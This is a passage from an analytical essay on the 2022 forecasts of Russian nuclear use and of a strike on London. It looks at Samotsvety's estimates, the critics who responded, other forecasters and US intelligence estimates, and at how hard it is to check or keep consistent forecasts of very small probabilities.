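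Some commenters thought such wide uncertainty was itself a reason to leave, because people could return if the danger turned out to be small but may die if they stayed and it was large. Others replied that the sensible test was still to compare expected hours lost with expected hours gained. The two views are closer than they look, because uncertainty raises the expected loss. The ordinary average of the seven answers for nuclear use within a month is 8.2%, compared with a pooled estimate of 5.3%, and there is a good case for using the ordinary average in a decision about expected hours.

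The journalist Kelsey Piper argued the opposite on the EA Forum (2022) on 4 October, in *Overreacting to current events can be very costly*. Many effective altruists were planning to leave if Russia used a nuclear weapon. Piper expected them to lose more by leaving than the risk justified, as she thought they had with Covid. They would spend money, work badly from remote places with poor internet and follow the news obsessively, possibly for months, until it was clear that the danger had passed. She put the expected loss from staying at 3 to 100 hours, rising sixfold after tactical nuclear use, and thought a panicked person could easily waste more than that. For those who did want to go, she suggested an ordinary town nearby. Santa Rosa would protect someone from San Francisco nearly as well as the mountains, at a much lower cost.

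Piper's argument is stronger for the weeks before any nuclear use than for the weeks after. With the corrected chain, a person who stayed in London for the two months after a tactical strike, whatever happened, would lose about 1,200 hours of expected life. A person who stayed but had a 75% chance of getting out in time would lose about 310 hours, or nearly two working months. A month or two in a town with good internet looks like a small sacrifice by comparison. But Piper pointed out that people can also leave a little later, and that comparing leaving immediately with never leaving makes leaving immediately look better than it is.

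A commenter replying to Piper drew a different lesson from Covid, which was that the community's larger failure had been to do too little about policy while its members concentrated on not catching the virus. Now many people were discussing when to leave the city, but almost nobody was discussing how to make a war less likely or protect others if one came.

### Had the March forecast been too low?

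Sempere worried that the size of the update reflected badly on the March forecast. A good forecaster already allows for news that might arrive later, so today's probability should equal the probability they expect, on average, to hold tomorrow. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If the forecast starts at *p*, the chance of it ever reaching *k* times *p* is at most 1/*k*, since otherwise the average would exceed *p*, so a fivefold rise should happen at most one time in five.

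Sempere concluded that the group should give probabilities closer to 50%, to allow for shocks it could not foresee. He also regretted discounting a former senior US official who had told him there was a 20% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by the end of the year.

Sempere's colleagues replied that the March forecast had covered only one month, even though the group had also expressed it as a yearly rate. They added that the world might have landed in the worst 10 to 20% of scenarios. The first point is right, because the martingale rule applies to successive forecasts of the same event, and a strike in October is a different event from a strike in March. The correction also left much less to explain, and Sempere moved the discussion to a footnote. But in March the group had written that the crisis would quite likely become less acute with time, and by its own later numbers the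 crisis had become more acute.

### Other forecasts that autumn

The October post compared its results with earlier ones but misquoted Scoblic. It listed him as giving a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within a month. Combined with his 65% chance that London would be hit in such an exchange, this implied a 3.2% chance of a strike on the city. In Scoblic's review, the 5% was the chance of a conventional war within a year. He put the chance of a nuclear exchange at about 0.10% a month, which implies about a 0.07% chance of a strike on London, so the post overstated his estimate nearly fiftyfold. The correct figure almost matches the 0.066% that Samotsvety's forecasters gave when asked directly. By that measure, the group had unknowingly moved close to its critic's estimate.

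Forecasts of nuclear use itself were closer together. The betting site Polymarket and the Metaculus crowd both put it at 6 to 7% by the end of the year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022) drew answers from 129 people. The Swift Centre, a London forecasting group, published a first estimate in UnHerd (2022) on 17 October and a lower one later that month in *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*.

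| Forecast | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 3 October | Russian nuclear use in Ukraine | one month | 5.3% |
| Polymarket, early October | Russian offensive nuclear use | to end of 2022 | 6% |
| Metaculus, early October | Nuclear detonation in Ukraine | to end of 2022 | 7% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Russian nuclear test or use | 6 October to 6 November | 7.7% |
| Swift Centre, 17 October | Hostile nuclear detonation in Europe | to 30 April 2023 | 9% |
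| Swift Centre, late October | Hostile nuclear detonation in Europe | to 30 April 2023 | 4% |

Swift's 9% over six and a half months fits between Samotsvety's 5.3% for one month and 16% for a year. If the risk is constant, 9% works out at about 1.3% per 30 days, a quarter of Samotsvety's monthly figure, but Samotsvety expected much of the danger to come early. The two forecasts are not independent, since about two people contributed to both.

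By late October Swift's forecasters had more than halved their estimate. One pointed out that Putin had just mobilised hundreds of thousands of men and begun bombing Ukraine's power grid, which suggested he still had conventional options. If Russia used a nuclear weapon, the forecasters estimated an 11% chance of an American nuclear strike on Russia within 90 days and a 5% chance of a nuclear war killing at least a million people.

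Samotsvety added a note on 19 October calling its own estimates out of date and pointing readers to Swift's. Sempere had asked a few more forecasters in the meantime, and their answers were lower.

The physicist Max Tegmark was far more pessimistic. In *Why I think there's a one-in-six chance of an imminent global nuclear war*, he put the chance of rapid escalation to all-out war at 70% once Russia and NATO had begun striking each other. According to a news report that Samotsvety quotes, he also cited the group's 16%. That is close to one in six, but it was the group's estimate for any nuclear use in Ukraine within a year. The group put the chance of nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine at 1.6%.

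### What the US government believed

American officials were more alarmed than most of these forecasters, although the public learned the details only later. According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, journalist Bob Woodward's 2024 book *War* describes intelligence from late September 2022 about conversations inside the Kremlin. The American estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 5% to 10% and then to 50%. Kühn (2026), in *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis*, puts the estimate at "fifty percent or higher".

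In Woodward's account, the 50% was conditional on Ukrainian forces surrounding 30,000 Russian troops at the southern city of Kherson. In W. J. Hennigan's *New York Times* essay, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, the condition is a Ukrainian breakthrough into Crimea. Comparing the 50% with Samotsvety's 5.3% requires multiplying it by the chance that the condition is met. If Ukraine had a one in ten chance of trapping the army at Kherson, that scenario alone would contribute 5%, which is close to Samotsvety's estimate.

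The gap is larger when the American figure is compared with Swift's forecasts of what would happen if Ukraine retook particular places. Swift's forecasters gave a 5.5% chance of nuclear use in the month after the fall of Chaplynka, near Crimea, and 3.2% if Russia lost all of the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions. The American figure was for a surrounded army rather than a lost region, and it had no stated time limit. Still, a tenfold difference suggests that the officials had information the forecasters lacked, or read too much into it. The National Security Desk notes that officials disagreed at the time about whether the Russian officers they overheard were planning a strike or doing routine contingency work.

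The Biden administration acted on the more worrying reading. On 21 October Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, and warned that after any nuclear use the United States would reconsider its limits on help to Ukraine. China's president, Xi Jinping, also agreed to warn Putin. On 27 October Putin said publicly that using nuclear weapons in Ukraine would make no political or military sense. On 9 November Russia announced its withdrawal from Kherson, and the 30,000 troops got back across the river. Ukraine never surrounded them, so the 50% estimate was not tested.

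Russia had not used a nuclear weapon in the war by mid-2026. Why it held back in 2022 remains unclear. Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, compared explanations based on calculated self-interest, moral norms and institutions. Kühn found that, without verifiable evidence from the Russian side, each could explain the outcome to some degree.

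## Can a forecast of so small a risk be checked?

No nuclear weapon hit London between 10 March and 10 April 2022, but that is almost no evidence that Samotsvety's forecast was right. Suppose one forecaster had given a strike on London that month a 0.012% chance, as the group did, and another had given it 0.12%. To compare them, divide the probability that the first gave to what actually happened by the probability that the second gave to it. For a quiet month:

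(1 − 0.00012) / (1 − 0.0012) = 1.001

Someone who trusted the two forecasts equally beforehand should now favour the lower one by 1.001 to 1. If both forecasters repeated their numbers every month and no strike occurred, these ratios would multiply, and it would take about 2,130 months, or 178 years, to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. Scoblic's figures imply a monthly chance of about 0.07%, which is closer to Samotsvety's, so reaching the same ratio between those two would take more than 340 years without a strike. But a single strike would immediately favour a forecast ten times higher than its rival by ten to one.

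Larger probabilities are only slightly easier to check. If one person gave Russian nuclear use in Ukraine a 5% chance and another gave it 20%, a period without nuclear use would favour the first forecast by a ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. The ratio would pass ten to one only after fourteen such periods.

Waiting longer does not help much either. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people before 2045. The median specialist gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. If no such catastrophe happens, the superforecasters will have given the outcome a probability only 1.04 times as high as the specialists did (99% against 95%), which is weak evidence that their forecast was better.

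Williams and colleagues describe a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, whose median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred in that time, but an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

### What a good record implies

Alexander trusted the March forecast because of Samotsvety's tournament results. Tournaments often use the Brier score, which in its simplest form squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If no strike happens that month, the scores for the forecasts of 0.012% and 0.12% differ by about a millionth of a point. On an ordinary question, if the event happens, a forecast of 70% beats one of 60% by 0.07 points, about 50,000 times as much. So a forecaster could be careless about every tiny probability and still win a tournament easily.

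Checking such a forecast by counting outcomes would take many thousands of questions, because only about one in 8,300 events with a 0.012% chance should occur. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) likewise argues that forecasters of nuclear use in general lack the data they normally use to calibrate themselves.

Breaking the forecast into steps seems to solve this problem only in part. Three of the four steps in the March chain had probabilities of 18%, 25% and 78%, well within the range where a good track record is informative. But the 18% is a forecast about a situation that has never arisen, so nobody has been able to score it. Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight similarly estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened from the sequences of events that could lead to them. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, sees promise in applying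 this method to nuclear deterrence, but also significant difficulties. One difference is that an engineer can test a valve many times, whereas nobody can run repeated small nuclear wars to measure how often they reach London.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity. It is the closest thing to a test of whether accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to forecasts like Samotsvety's. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well, and that individuals failed to beat a simple rule predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not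 happen.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophic risks up to 2100, and this result is more relevant to the London forecast. If the most accurate people had tended to give low risks, Alexander would have had some reason to trust a low number from a successful team. The result gives his argument no support, though the test is weak because 38 questions are too few to rank people very precisely and few of them concerned nuclear weapons.

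Samotsvety's dispute with Scoblic also raised the older question of whether good generalists forecast better than specialists. Yagudin and a co-author who goes by "technicalities" reviewed all the studies they could find in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), posted on the day the London forecasters began work. They were confident that top forecasters beat the public and simple models, but few studies had compared top forecasters with experts.

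Amateur forecasters and American intelligence analysts did about equally well when both groups used prediction markets. The popular claim that superforecasters outperformed the analysts by 30% came from a study that pooled the amateurs' answers with a better method than the analysts' answers, and the amateurs included thousands of people who were not superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournaments, acknowledged in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that it had no data on whether any individual superforecaster had been more accurate than any individual analyst.

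Yagudin and Gavin Leech returned to the subject in the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters* (2023), where they put the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. In another project, with 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters beat the expert average by 3%, and experts with forecasting experience did best. They also included a failure on a question much closer to the London forecast. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion of Ukraine, forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv.

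An advantage of 3 or 10% in average accuracy is not enough to choose between two estimates that differ by a factor of fifteen. On nuclear questions, specialists may even have the advantage. Tetlock and Karvetski (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to borders. But the specialists' lead disappeared when the analysis assumed a single rare event, a nuclear war before 2022.

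### Do the answers fit together?

A forecast like this can be checked for consistency without waiting for a war. Someone whose probabilities for three steps multiply to 0.02% should also answer close to 0.02% when asked directly how likely it is that all three happen. If the two answers are far apart, at least one is probably wrong.

A commenter on the October forecast, whom one of the forecasters addressed as Dan, ran this sort of check on all seven people who had given answers. On seven of the eight questions that Dan compared, the highest and lowest answers were more than a hundredfold apart in odds, and on one of those they were a millionfold apart. The odds for Russian nuclear use in Ukraine within a month had one of the narrower ranges, from 1:999 to 1:2.7, a factor of 369.

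Dan then applied three checks to each forecaster:

| Check | What failed it |
|---|---|
| Is any answer more than a hundredfold in odds from everyone else's? | One forecaster gave a 0.001% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine within a year, when the next lowest answer was 1.5%. Another was 99.85% sure that London would be hit within a month of the first nuclear weapon outside Ukraine, when the next highest answer was 50%. |
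| Do the monthly and yearly answers make sense together? | Two forecasters implied that if the conflict spread within a year, there was less than a 10% chance of this happening in the first month. |
| Does the direct answer for London match the forecaster's own multiplied steps? | The direct answers ranged from 0.57 to 48 times the product, and four of the seven were at least 8 times as high. |

Three of the seven forecasters passed all three checks, and the other four each failed at least two. Dan concluded that pooling the forecasts had mostly filtered out careless answers, when it should have combined seven considered views.

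A forecast can fail a check without contradicting itself. A forecast far from the crowd's can also be right. One Samotsvety forecaster recalled giving a 10 to 20% chance to a tied national election when the crowd's forecast was near zero, but admitted to having been wrong at other times. The same forecaster could imagine the risk being low in the first month after a nuclear strike, because the shock might pause the fighting while governments talked.

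Even a gap between the direct answer and the product, which the third check looks for, can have a coherent explanation. The multiplied steps cover only wars that begin with nuclear use in Ukraine. One forecaster wrote that their direct answer for London was barely above the answer they would give if Russia used no nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from elsewhere, such as a false alarm, should give a direct answer much higher than the product.

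This doesn't reconcile the pooled figures, though. The group's direct estimate for London in October was 0.066%, while multiplying its estimates for the separate steps gave 0.019%, and counting wars that start in other ways explains little of the difference. If anything, the direct estimate should have been lower, because it covered only one month and the steps allowed up to three. Sempere thought a threefold difference was fairly normal for events with a probability below 1%.

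Samotsvety replied that some of the problems came from working quickly, a bit like an emergency response team. It was also less worried than Dan because it had dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question. Trimming handles a single outlier well, but it works less well for the direct question about London, where four of the seven answers looked too high compared with the same forecasters' step-by-step estimates and trimming could remove only two. Another forecaster had expected the mismatch, because people have very little sense of such low probabilities unless they break them into steps.

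In an experiment, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, but added that forecasting low probabilities was "very little studied". In its later review of the tournament, the institute still listed better methods for doing so as future work.

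Specialists have trouble with consistency too. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops at which 36 experts and skilled forecasters considered imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. They estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate from one stage to the next, ending with a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, the estimates for that last stage differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Part of such gaps comes from multiplying the chances of each step. Five steps with a 10% chance each give 1 in 100,000, while lowering each chance to 1% gives 1 in 10 billion.

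The participants said that they could hardly tell how a crisis would unfold. Yet their estimates implied, on average, a 70 to 75% chance that a crisis ending in an attack on an American state would follow one particular route out of sixteen. For one North Korean crisis, one participant was 99.999% sure that any such attack would come straight after the initial clash, while another was certain that it would come only after the crisis had passed through every intermediate stage.

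Consistency checks can catch mistakes like these, but they cannot show that a forecast is right. A forecaster could give the first step a tenth of its true probability, give a matching answer to the direct question, and still pass every check.

### What doubt does to the expected risk

If nobody can check the forecast, a reader has to allow for error, which raises the expected risk. Correcting an estimate that is a hundred times too high lowers it only to about zero, but correcting one that is a hundred times too low adds 99 times its original size. For errors that large, even a small chance that the forecast is too low outweighs a much larger chance that it is too high.

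Lifland's first guesses, which included a 5% chance of a hundredfold error, multiply the expected risk by 7.75, from 24 to 186 micromorts. The expected loss from staying in London rises from about 10 hours of life to about 80, or two working weeks, and the case for staying becomes much less clear. With his revised chances of 10% and 0.5%, the multiplier is about 2.4:

0.895 + (0.10 × 10) + (0.005 × 100) = 2.395

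If we allow for the estimate being too high as well, this figure falls to about 20 hours, which is Lifland's rough doubling. Most people would still lose more than that by leaving for a month.

So the advice could depend on whether the chance of a hundredfold error was 5% or 0.5%, which is at least as hard to check as the forecast itself. His probabilities also leave out any mistakes that the hundred excellent forecasters in his comparison would all share.

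### A bet on nuclear war

One commenter suggested that Samotsvety's forecast might be too low by a factor of ten to a hundred. A hundredfold error would mean a 6.7% chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia within the month. To test how seriously people took that possibility, Samotsvety offered to bet $15,000 against $1,000 that there would be no exchange.

People can bet on a nuclear war if the side that doubts it will happen pays first, since collecting afterwards may be impossible. Samotsvety would send the money immediately, and the commenter could spend it while it was still worth something. The commenter would repay it with interest if there was no war, and would owe nothing if there was.

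At these odds, the commenter would break even if the chance of war was 1 in 16 (6.25%), so someone who believed it was 6.7% should have been willing to accept, but only just. The commenter replied that 6.7% was only an upper bound, which they too found implausible, and asked instead about odds for the tenfold error. A fair bet at 0.67% would need about $148,000 against $1,000, so such bets quickly become impractical as the probabilities fall.

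The offer was useful because it made the commenter say which numbers they believed. The result of the bet would have been much less informative, because Samotsvety would almost certainly have won the $1,000 whether the true risk was 0.067% or 0.67%, and probably even at 6.7%.

### Is it better not to give a number?

Some critics think such forecasts are a mistake. In October 2022, Amy J. Nelson and Alexander H. Montgomery argued in Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* that there is no way to judge between people's subjective estimates. They said superforecasting cannot help because it relies on good base rates, and nuclear war has none. This is close to Scoblic's point about Knightian uncertainty. Nelson and Montgomery also warned that public estimates tend to rise with every threat from Moscow, since threats are public and efforts to calm a crisis are often private.

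The Cuban missile crisis illustrates the problem. President John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in a hundred. The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence for Bundy's estimate, because it was 1.5 to 2 times as likely under Bundy's estimate as under Kennedy's.

Brookings recommends that analysts make relative claims, such as "more than yesterday", and focus on the ways a war could start and how to make them less likely. This is sensible advice for a government, but much less useful to someone deciding whether to leave London. That person already knows the risk has gone up and needs to know whether it is large enough to justify a month's rent elsewhere. Anyone who stays or leaves acts on some rough probability, even if they never write it down.

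The Carnegie Endowment takes a middle position, recommending that forecasters keep giving numbers but round them to one significant figure, or even to the nearest power of ten, and state their uncertainty prominently. Williams and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which rounding forecasts into broad ranges made them less accurate, but that study used a geopolitical tournament, where forecasters had plenty of outcomes to learn from. Samotsvety's forecasters had none for London, and they disagreed with each other by far more than the difference between 24 micromorts and "a few tens".
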